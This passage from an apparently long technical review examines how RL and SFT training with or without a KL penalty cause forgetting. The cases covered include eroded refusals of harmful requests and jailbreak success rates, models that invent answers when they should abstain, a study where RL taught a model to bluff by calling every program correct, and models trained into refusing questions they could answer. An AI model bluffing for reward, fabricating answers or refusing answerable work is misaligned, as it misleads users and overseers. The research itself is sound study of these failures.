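Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for signs of a coming refusal in the model's activations instead of its text. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell refusals of harmful requests from normal answers to ordinary chat. The training data was 256 examples, each represented by the last layer's activations at the final token, and the probe classified more than 95% of new examples correctly. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They call the probability it outputs the refusal score.

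In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose gradually during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same family. It then dropped sharply, in what is called the refusal cliff, over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning just before the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and had the model answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. They also traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. When they disabled those heads, harmful answers fell below 10%.

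RLVR doesn't always produce the cliff. Yin and colleagues found little or none in Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, which they class as RLVR models. They analyzed the cliff more closely in distilled R1 models, which learned to reason by SFT. They didn't compare KL settings, so their results can't show whether the cliff depends on β.

A high refusal score in the middle of the reasoning may also mean only that the text concerns something harmful, not that the model intends to refuse. All the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and all the normal answers from ordinary chat, so the two groups differed in topic as well as outcome. Models can represent harm separately from willingness to comply. Yong and Bach found that the directions for the two in the activations were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical.

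Ri and colleagues addressed this problem more directly by training a probe to predict the model's eventual decision to refuse or answer, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The probe used only the activations at the first reasoning token, before the model had written out any reasoning. Given one prompt the model would refuse and one it would answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Text alone predicted the decision little better than chance.

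Reasoning after the first fifth of a trace rarely changed whether the model refused. The researchers kept that first fifth, sampled several final answers from that point and measured how often they disagreed. They used the formula 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, which gives 0 for full agreement and 1 for an even split. The result was below 0.2 in every model, where 0.2 corresponds to about 5% of answers going against the majority. About 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the reasoning came when the outcome was already almost certain.

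These findings make it less likely that the written reasoning usually causes the harmful answer, at least in the four models Ri and colleagues tested. Yin and colleagues found the clearest cliffs in other models, so the mechanism may differ between families. An excuse in the first fifth of the reasoning could also influence the answer without causing a later change in the model's decision. But if a model is often set to comply before it starts to reason, training must also have changed how it responds to the request itself.

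### How little safety data brings refusals back

Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 examples used for s1.1-7B and retrained the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores on mathematics and science questions did not fall. About 37% of the new model's safe answers came after reasoning that still contained an excuse. Protection was weaker on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%.

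This result shows prevention, although it is often described as a repair. The safety examples were present throughout the reasoning training, so the model may never have lost its refusals. Xie and colleagues tested repair by fine-tuning the finished s1.1-7B model on safety data. Ten examples raised its average safety rate on three test sets from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the source of the examples. But the repaired models also refused between 48% and 70% of harmless prompts that look harmful, whereas s1.1-7B had refused none.

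Larger repairs can badly damage reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this loss the safety tax. They measured it on s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers to 60.4% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 16.7% for the instruction-tuned model it came from. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs a short fixed thought with a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains longer reasoning. The table shows their results alongside those of three other studies. Harm is the percentage of requests or attacks that obtained a harmful answer, and reasoning is accuracy in per cent.

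| Study and safety data | Model | Examples | Harm, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 60.4 → 0.8 | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 60.4 → 30.8 | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 1,000 | 55.1 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal reworded by the model | s1.1-7B | 1,000 | 55.1 → 1.9 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
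| Yin and colleagues, examples with the largest cliff | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 700 | 31.2 → 3.0 | 45.4 → 44.7 |
| Mao and colleagues, corrected reasoning | Qwen3-32B | From 15,000 requests | 39.8 → 6.1 | 85.8 → 84.9 |

The studies used different tests, so levels can be compared only within a study. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy below the 40.8% it had scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful compliance at almost twice the original rate.

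How much reasoning ability a model loses in the repair depends on more than the amount of safety data. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words before training it on them, which preserved most of its reasoning at nearly the same level of safety. They also found that the more the repair changed a model's answers to mathematics problems, the more its accuracy fell. When they trained a small set of added weights on the reworded examples instead of the whole model, average safety reached 98.7% with no loss of accuracy.

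RL can also restore safety when the reward includes it. Jia and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with REINFORCE++ on safety prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests from AIR-Bench rose from 26% to 66%, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. The algorithm included a KL penalty, but there was no comparison run at β = 0, so it is unclear whether the penalty protected the model's reasoning.

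### What this leaves for the penalty to explain

The models refuse again when their reasoning is cut short, or after training on ten examples, which suggests that they had not completely forgotten their safety training. If reasoning training had erased their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, they could not keep describing the requests as illegal in their reasoning. Yong and Bach also contrast forgetting with this continued recognition of harm, and Xie and colleagues suggest that safety training activates knowledge the model already has.

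Easy recovery is weaker evidence that the original refusal behaviour survived, because a model can relearn a simple response quickly. The high rate of refusals on harmless prompts suggests that this happened to some extent. The experiment lacked a control in which a base model without any refusal training was fine-tuned on the same ten examples. If that model learned to refuse just as fast, the speed of the repair would be little evidence of what reasoning training had left intact. Yin and colleagues' 700 examples already worked on distilled models made from base models, which may have had few refusals to restore.

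Weak anchoring to the starting model may therefore still contribute. In s1.1-7B, the activation pattern linked to compliance was already stronger than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about the request. Training had changed how the weights process harmful requests, and a limit on drift might have reduced that change. Xie and colleagues' repairs show the same trade-off in reverse, since safety training damaged reasoning less when it moved the model less. But s1.1-7B was trained with SFT, so the limit would have had to apply during SFT rather than RL.

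When RL starts from a model that SFT has already made less safe, a strong KL penalty may even get in the way, as it could have in the last phase of R1's training. Suppose that the reference model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time and a safer model would comply 5% of the time. By the same calculation as before, moving to the safer behaviour requires a divergence of at least

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.20) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.80) ≈ 1.34 nats

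A KL penalty computed on that request would discourage the change. If it were computed only on mathematics, it would still pull the model towards a starting model that already complies.

The KL penalty could matter more when RL begins from an instruction-tuned model and has to teach it to reason at length. If long reasoning weakens refusals, a penalty that slows this learning could make the model look safer only because it reasons less. Testing each trained model with reasoning switched on and off would help separate the effect of reasoning from a broader change in the weights, because a loss of refusals that persists with reasoning off must come from the broader change.

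## Training with and without the penalty: what is forgotten

In their β ablation, Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with and without the KL penalty, and their measures of forgetting included two safety test sets. Removing the penalty made little difference to how much the models learned or forgot, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. But the published scores average the safety tests with other tasks, so they are less informative about refusals than separate safety scores would have been.

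### The experiment

The four models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All are finished assistants, so they had refusals to lose. Chen and colleagues trained each of them with GRPO on one task at a time:

- IFEval (13,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 training data): follow instructions with constraints that a program can check.
- MMLU (12,000 prompts): answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
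- Countdown (10,000 prompts): combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

The "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task. The "drop" is the average fall in accuracy on five other tasks: the two tasks not used for training, competition mathematics, and the safety sets WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. A negative drop means the model improved on average on these five tasks.

In the runs with a penalty, Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, which is strong for this kind of training, and kept the starting model as the reference throughout. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the same algorithm and the same reward for a correct answer, but its β was fifty times smaller. If removing the stronger penalty changes little, removing one as weak as DeepSeek's should matter even less, at least for answers of similar length.

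The runs at β = 0 had few other restraints. GRPO's clipping takes effect only if the model has changed since it sampled its answers, and Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after sampling. The learning rate for the two larger models was 0.000005, which is higher than the rate DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and about 17 times the rate used for Tülu 3 8B.

The table shows results for the two larger models in percentage points. The GRPO runs used the KL penalty. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer with others in a group. The SFT runs used correct answers written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

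| Model | Training | IFEval gain / drop | MMLU gain / drop | Countdown gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Llama 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Qwen 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
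| Qwen 7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |

In five of the six GRPO runs, the average score on other tasks changed by half a point or less. Chen and colleagues report a similar trade-off between gains on the trained task and drops on other tasks with no penalty (β = 0) for both Qwen models on every task and for the Llama models on MMLU and Countdown. These models made large gains and kept their other skills.

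### The exception: Llama models trained on instruction following

With the penalty, Llama 8B gained 18.4 points on IFEval and lost 3.4 on the other tasks. Llama 1B lost 1.6 points on the other tasks. Each drop was the model's largest in any of its GRPO runs. Chen and colleagues chart the results without the penalty (β = 0) but give no figures for the difference in their text. They argue that the penalty is not a major reason why RL forgets little, so an exception for the Llama models implies that they did worse without the penalty. They may have learned less, forgotten more, or both.

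The exception is a case where RL was already causing some forgetting. On MMLU and Countdown, RL caused almost no forgetting at either value of β, so a penalty had little to prevent. The penalty may therefore help only when a training task conflicts with something the model already does.

Instruction following is the most likely of the three tasks to conflict with refusals. An answer earns reward by meeting every constraint in the prompt, such as a required length or format, and a refusal often doesn't. Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 also built on Llama 3.1, was trained partly on the same kind of data and became more vulnerable to jailbreaks during RLVR. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 7B was trained on the same prompts and lost only 0.2 points on average.

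### Two safety tests inside an average

WildJailbreak comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) and contains both direct requests and complex jailbreaks. WildGuardTest is the test portion of WildGuardMix, Ai2's collection of 92,000 labelled examples for content moderation, in 13 risk categories. Chen and colleagues chose safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety, which makes safety a sensitive measure of forgetting. They don't report separate scores for the two tests in their main results or appendix.

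Two of the five tasks in the average are safety tests. Llama 8B's drop of 3.4 points on IFEval therefore corresponds to a total of 17 points across the five tasks. If the whole loss fell on the safety tests, each would have dropped by 8.5 points. It could equally have fallen on mathematics and general knowledge, with no loss of safety.

Refusals could have changed even where the average drop is near zero. For Qwen 7B on IFEval, the average drop of 0.2 points would fit a loss of 5 points on each safety test if the other three tasks had each improved by 3. The comparison between β = 0.05 and β = 0 has the same weakness. But a large, consistent effect of the penalty on refusals could stay hidden only if scores on the other tasks had changed by matching amounts in the opposite direction for every model and task except the Llama runs on IFEval. That is unlikely, but a hidden effect of a few points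 remains possible.

### Training on the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues consider three differences between GRPO and SFT that could explain why GRPO forgets less: the KL penalty, the way GRPO scores answers relative to each other, and the source of the training text. Removing the penalty usually changed little. REINFORCE, which doesn't use relative scoring, learned less than GRPO but still forgot far less than SFT. That leaves the source of the text. In RL, the model learns from answers it has just written (on-policy data).

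They tested this explanation by changing the SFT data. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the Qwen models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Their accuracy on the new task was about the same as, or higher than, after SFT on the larger model's answers. SFT has no KL penalty, so recent data from the model itself was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. This result is also consistent with the large safety losses of models such as s1.1, which learned to reason from another model's text.

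A simulation offers a possible mechanism. Let π* be the ideal distribution over answers. SFT on samples from π* minimises

−Σ π*(y) · log π(y) = KL( π* ‖ π ) + H( π* )

Training cannot change H(π*), the entropy of the ideal distribution. By the same algebra as in Cho and colleagues' argument, RL with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL( π ‖ π* ). SFT pushes the model to cover all the answers that are common under π*, because KL( π* ‖ π ) is large if the model rarely gives them. RL can succeed by concentrating on some of the good answers, since KL( π ‖ π* ) is large if the model often gives answers that are rare under π*. One might therefore expect a model to lose old skills more readily under RL than under SFT.

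In the simulation, an answer is a single number, and π* has two humps. The old hump, around −3.0, holds three quarters of the probability and represents existing knowledge. The new hump, around 3.5, holds the rest and represents the new task. Chen and colleagues measured how much of each hump the model covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained the model until its coverage of the new hump had risen by 0.9.

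The first experiment used a model with only one hump, which started near the old hump and could reach the new one only by moving away from the old. The model's coverage of the old hump fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL, which matches the expectation that RL causes more forgetting.

A model with two humps is a closer analogy for a language model, which can give many kinds of answers. The model began with three quarters of its probability around −3.5 and a quarter around 0.5. The SFT examples came from the new hump at 3.5, where the model had almost no probability. Training on them stretched the smaller hump to reach 3.5, then moved probability there from the old hump, whose coverage fell by 0.12. Under RL, the examples came from the model itself. Most fell in the old hump, where the model already nearly matched π*, so they changed little. Among the others, larger numbers were better,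 so the smaller hump moved from 0.5 towards 3.5 while the old one stayed largely intact.

This protection has limits even in the simulation. The smaller hump initially had to move 3 units, and when Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6, RL began to cause forgetting as well. By analogy, training on a task far from anything the model already does could still damage old skills.

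The simulation also resembles RL with a KL penalty more closely than RL without one. Its π* contains the old hump, so the ideal solution includes the old knowledge. A KL penalty has a similar effect, because the optimum is then the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. At β = 0, the objective does not favour keeping old answers that earn no reward. The simulation also places old and new behaviour in a single distribution, whereas refusals and mathematical answers are responses to different prompts. The training runs at β = 0 are therefore stronger evidence than the simulation.

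### Drift without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give an explanation that also applies at β = 0. Suppose that the starting model π₀ solves a problem with probability p, and let q be any distribution that contains only correct answers. Write π₀(· | correct) for the starting model's distribution restricted to its correct answers. Then

KL( q ‖ π₀ ) = KL( q ‖ π₀(· | correct) ) − log p

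The divergence is smallest when q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, where it equals −log p. This is only 0.69 nats for a problem the model solves half the time and 2.3 nats for one it solves a tenth of the time. Sampling answers and reinforcing the correct ones pushes the model towards this distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL without a penalty ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is generally not true of a neural network.

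A KL penalty is less necessary if RL already tends towards the solution nearest the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They did dozens of runs with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older skills. Under GRPO, the average score on six general benchmarks stayed nearly constant as accuracy on the new task rose, whereas under SFT it fell. But none of the benchmarks measured refusals, and the study had no runs with a penalty for comparison.

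They also found that drift on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting better than the other measurements they tried. They tested this most thoroughly on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise digits and clothing and was then trained further only on whether digits were odd or even. A curve based on KL( π₀ ‖ π ) explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The reverse divergence, which the KL penalty uses, explained 93%, and measures of change in the weights explained 34% to 58%. For language models, drift explained 71% of the variation.

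These results give some support to the concern about missing penalties. If drift on the training prompts predicts forgetting, penalizing that drift could reduce forgetting, even on prompts that training never covers. Shenfeld and colleagues also built digit labels that solved the new task with the least possible drift. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that RL drifts more than it needs to.

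Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their two smallest models. Each cell below gives the drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the drift KL( π₀ ‖ π ) on the new task. Self-SFT is SFT on the starting model's own correct answers.

| Model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Llama 1B | Self-SFT | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
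| Llama 1B | SFT | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Self-SFT | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |

Across all 18 runs, drift and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52. Much of the reason it is so weak is that the runs are pooled across tasks, and drift was far larger on Countdown than on the other two. When calculated separately for each task from the same figures, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the others. With only six runs per task, these correlations mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT.

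Similar amounts of drift can still have very different effects. On MMLU, Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points after drifting by 3.0 under Self-SFT, while Llama 1B lost 0.3 after drifting by 4.1 under GRPO. Drift and harm were also only loosely related in the released reasoning models in the audit. All the GRPO runs in the table used the penalty, so without drift figures for β = 0, we can't tell whether the penalty kept the models closer to their starting point or whether they would have stayed as close without it.

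### A case where a weaker penalty went with a larger loss

*Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports heavy losses after GRPO, and the run with the weaker penalty lost more. In the task, a model sees a target image of a room in a simulated home and must move and turn, one action at a time, until its view matches the image exactly, then stop. Before RL, Qwen3.5-9B was trained with SFT on an expert program's routes, with a written rationale for each action.

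The model then trained with GRPO on single steps from the expert's routes. The reward was 1 for choosing the expert's action, 0.1 for a different action in the right format, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. The table shows the model's performance on 500 complete tasks, in per cent.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO, β = 0.05 | After GRPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 24.8 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
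| Success, one room, many objects in view | 40.8 | 32.8 | 20.8 |
| Success, one room, few objects in view | 38.4 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Success, several rooms, many objects in view | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Success, several rooms, few objects in view | 11.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Stops made at the wrong place | 2.4 | 10.9 | 23.5 |

The 5.6-point gap between the two values of β is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the tasks as independent. But each value had only one training run, and chance differences between runs could account for part of the gap. Neither run used β = 0.

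The model had learned the single steps reasonably well. It chose the expert's action 72.1% of the time at β = 0.01 and 78% of the time in a run at β = 0.001. Li and colleagues attribute its failure on complete tasks to compounding errors. If every step had to match the expert's, a model that matched 72% of them would complete a five-step route about 19% of the time and a twenty-step route about 0.1% of the time. In practice other routes can also succeed, but the model had trained only on positions along the expert's route and never learned to recover from a mistake.

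This qualifies the explanation based on the model's own answers. The model wrote the answers it learned from, but the expert determined the situations it wrote them in. A reasoning model that trains on mathematics and later receives harmful requests also faces prompts unlike those in its training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a penalty computed on the expert's positions seems to have preserved some skill at other positions, and protecting refusals would require the same kind of transfer. But the protection was limited, as the model lost two fifths of its successes even at β = 0.05.

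The value of β did not determine the outcome on its own. Li and colleagues also ran GRPO on complete routes that the model chose itself, again at β = 0.01, and success rose from 50.8% to 51.4%. That run started from a different SFT model and used a learning rate ten times lower, so the choice of training situations may not account for the whole difference. All of these results concern skill at a task, and the loss was on the task that the training was meant to improve. They show that a stronger penalty can accompany a smaller loss, but they don't measure refusals.

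### Longer training and longer reasoning

Chen and colleagues' experiment used less training than many reasoning models receive. It sampled 100,000 to 130,000 answers over two passes through the data, with five answers per prompt, whereas DeepScaleR and R1-Zero learned from millions. The experiment's largest model had 8 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for reasoning, but the training did not aim to produce the long chains of thought that may themselves weaken refusals.

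Longer runs at β = 0 don't necessarily drift without limit. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without a penalty on about a million sampled answers. Divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. That run started from a base model, so it had few refusals to lose. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* found that GRPO caused minimal forgetting across different learning rates and training lengths, whereas forgetting under SFT depended heavily on these settings. That study trained models to classify small images, a task very different from extended reasoning.

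In the Tülu 3 development experiments, by contrast, a smaller β usually lowered the average score. But the two groups used different RL algorithms and starting models, and Lambert and colleagues did not include β = 0 in that comparison.

None of these experiments reported refusals for an instruction-tuned model trained to reason at length both with and without the penalty. The closest evidence, from Chen and colleagues, makes it unlikely that the penalty has a large general effect on safety in short runs on small models. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, one that appears only after millions of sampled answers, or a loss of refusals in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

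## Unanswerable questions: the loss of “I don't know”

A model can also decline a question because the question has no answer or the model doesn't know it. In their audit, Kini and colleagues counted two kinds of error: refusing harmless questions and answering questions whose answers the model could not know. Mathematics training affects refusals of unanswerable questions more directly than refusals of harmful requests, because "I don't know" is a possible reply to any maths problem and RLVR normally gives it no reward.

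### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether RL on solvable problems makes models answer unsolvable ones. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data came from the roughly 40,000 competition problems Agentica had used for DeepScaleR. Each run used PPO with β = 0.001 and sampled about 205,000 answers over 200 steps.

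Every question came with an instruction to give “I don't know” as the final answer if the model didn't know. The researchers counted only that phrase as a refusal, so a model that explained the flaw in other words got no credit. They used three sets of unanswerable questions:

- UMWP: 600 mathematical word problems.
- SelfAware: 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.
- SUM: 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact.

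All four models refused fewer questions after RL on each of the three sets. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before RL and 8% after it, a difference of about ten standard errors. Shi and colleagues call this loss of refusals the "hallucination tax" because the models invent answers instead. They report relative falls of more than 80%, but the models had refused at most about 20% of questions on average before training, so the falls in percentage points were smaller.

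The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only “I don't know” on those. The table compares models after RL without and with this replacement. Values are percentages.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 |
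| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 |

For three of the models, a small change in the training data raised refusals far above their original level. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed the new data to make up 30% of the mix, perhaps because it rarely wrote “I don't know”, which left few such answers for RL to reinforce. β was 0.001 with and without the new data, so the KL penalty can't explain the increase in refusals.

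The high scores on SelfAware could come from indiscriminate refusal, because Shi and colleagues tested the models on unanswerable factual questions but not on answerable ones. A model that replied “I don't know” to everything outside mathematics would score 100%. The scores therefore don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may also come from unnecessary refusals. In the researchers' check, about 13% of the problems that o3-mini had edited were not properly unanswerable, so training probably rewarded some false claims of ignorance.

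### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's guess at a hard problem is right 10% of the time, and it gets one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or for abstaining (saying “I don't know”). Over 100 such problems, guessing scores 10 points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right.

Ordinary RLVR trains only on solvable problems, so the reward never directly favours guessing on unsolvable ones. But it discourages the model from abstaining on solvable problems, and nothing in the training rewards the model for telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

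One remedy is to subtract λ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q − λ(1 − q) points on average. This is positive only if q is above λ/(1 + λ), a threshold known as Chow's rule. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average.

### How the KL penalty can fail

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action* that this remedy can make the model stop answering even questions it knows how to answer. The KL penalty may do almost nothing to reverse this.

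Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the average score for answering. Training changes P through its log-odds, v = log( P / (1 − P) ), which start at v₀. A small increase in v raises P by P(1 − P) times that amount. The expected score is P · m, so its gradient is P(1 − P) · m. The KL divergence of the choice between answering and abstaining has gradient P(1 − P) · (v − v₀). Together, the reward and the KL penalty therefore push v by

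P(1 − P) · [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. At any given distance from v₀, the reward's push and the pull back towards the original behaviour are therefore both about 250 times weaker in the second case.

This factor slows training but doesn't cause the collapse by itself. If the model could adjust v separately for each question, v would settle at v₀ + m/β, where the bracket is zero. With a small β, the model would then answer nearly all the questions worth answering and few others. But the same weights determine v for every question. Suppose that λ is 4.5 and the model knows half the questions well (q = 0.9) and half badly (q = 0.2). Answering earns 0.45 points on the easy questions and loses 3.4 on the hard ones, so the hard questions lower the model's shared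 tendency to answer much more strongly than the easy ones raise it. Once the model rarely answers anything, it gets little training signal for telling the two kinds apart.

The KL penalty doesn't strongly discourage total abstention either. If a model that originally answers 88% of questions stops answering altogether, it diverges by −log 0.12, or 2.1 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.11 points per question, while abstaining avoids a loss of about 1.3 points in the example above. The standard objective doesn't use the opposite divergence, KL( π₀ ‖ π ), which grows without limit as answers disappear and would preserve some of them.

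Che and colleagues varied β only in simulation, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the collapse progressed in nearly the same way at every value. The average reward rose towards zero as the model answered fewer questions, so the training curve appeared to show improvement. The simulated model eventually began to recover, 26% sooner at the largest β than at the smallest. Replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on changes to the model's weights prevented most of the damage when the model was moderately good or better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

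The researchers reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on short factual questions. Four fifths of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and it answered the rest correctly at least 90% of the time. On 500 new easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time on average. In paired runs that removed the hard questions' reward signal but kept their KL penalty, the median stayed at 100%. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was nearly zero, as the theory predicts. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

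Che and colleagues chose this mixture of questions so that a model that answered everything would lose points, and they made the model choose in its first token whether to answer or refuse. They acknowledge that earlier studies with λ = 1 reduced hallucination without runaway refusal, and suggest this may be because those studies used easier training questions. Their solution is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to withhold low-confidence answers only after training.

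### What a larger β might preserve

In the hallucination tax, the model loses abstentions instead of answers. The formula v₀ + m/β still applies, with λ = 0, so m = q. For example, a model might originally abstain on a training problem 30% of the time, with 10% of its guesses being right. If training could adjust this problem separately, the KL penalty would preserve the following rates of abstention.

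| β | Abstention once training settles |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Practically 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 1 | 28% |

By this calculation, the penalty in Shi and colleagues' experiment was far too weak to preserve abstention. Most of it would disappear even at β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used in their ablation. Keeping half would take a β of about 0.11. The calculation assumes that guessing accuracy stays fixed and that training runs until the rates settle, so a smaller β could still slow the loss in a short run. Any protection for unsolvable problems would be less direct, because they are not in the training data.

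### When RL teaches a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes how the choice of reward can make a model honest or teach it to make claims it can't support. In one task, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. It earned b points for answering “correct”, which was not checked, and r points for answering “buggy”, but only if it also supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns pr points on average. GRPO favours the honest attempt if pr/b is above 1 and the bluff of answering “correct” if it is below 1.

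A 3-billion-parameter coding model started with p = 0.735 and identified 66% of buggy programs. With b = 0.3 and r = 0.388, the ratio pr/b was 0.95, and within 20 steps the model labeled every program as correct. With r = 0.817, the ratio was 2, and the model identified 74% of the buggy programs after 100 steps.

Two effects complicate the rule:

- Training can improve p. In a logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered from an early fall in honesty. Four other runs paid honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all of them collapsed.
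- Programs that really are correct also push the model towards “correct”. Just above a ratio of 1, this can make honesty fall at first, until the model has learned those programs and their push fades.

Bottman and Oblomkov also applied the rule to “I don't know”. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. Before RL, the model got 70% of its answers right and abstained on 2% of test problems.

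| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At λ = 2.93, the model started below the break-even accuracy but passed it within 40 steps, so it kept answering. At λ = 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering, and it ended up abstaining even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before RL. All these runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, and changing λ, which sets the score for a wrong answer, was enough to move the model from almost no abstention to almost total abstention.

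Another run resembles the hallucination tax more closely. When the researchers trained the coding model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 0% within 30 steps. Similarly, Shi and colleagues originally trained their models only on problems where attempting an answer was right, and the models then attempted unsolvable problems too. The KL penalty did not prevent this in the coding model either, although there was only one such run.

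### Why refusals of harmful requests may behave differently

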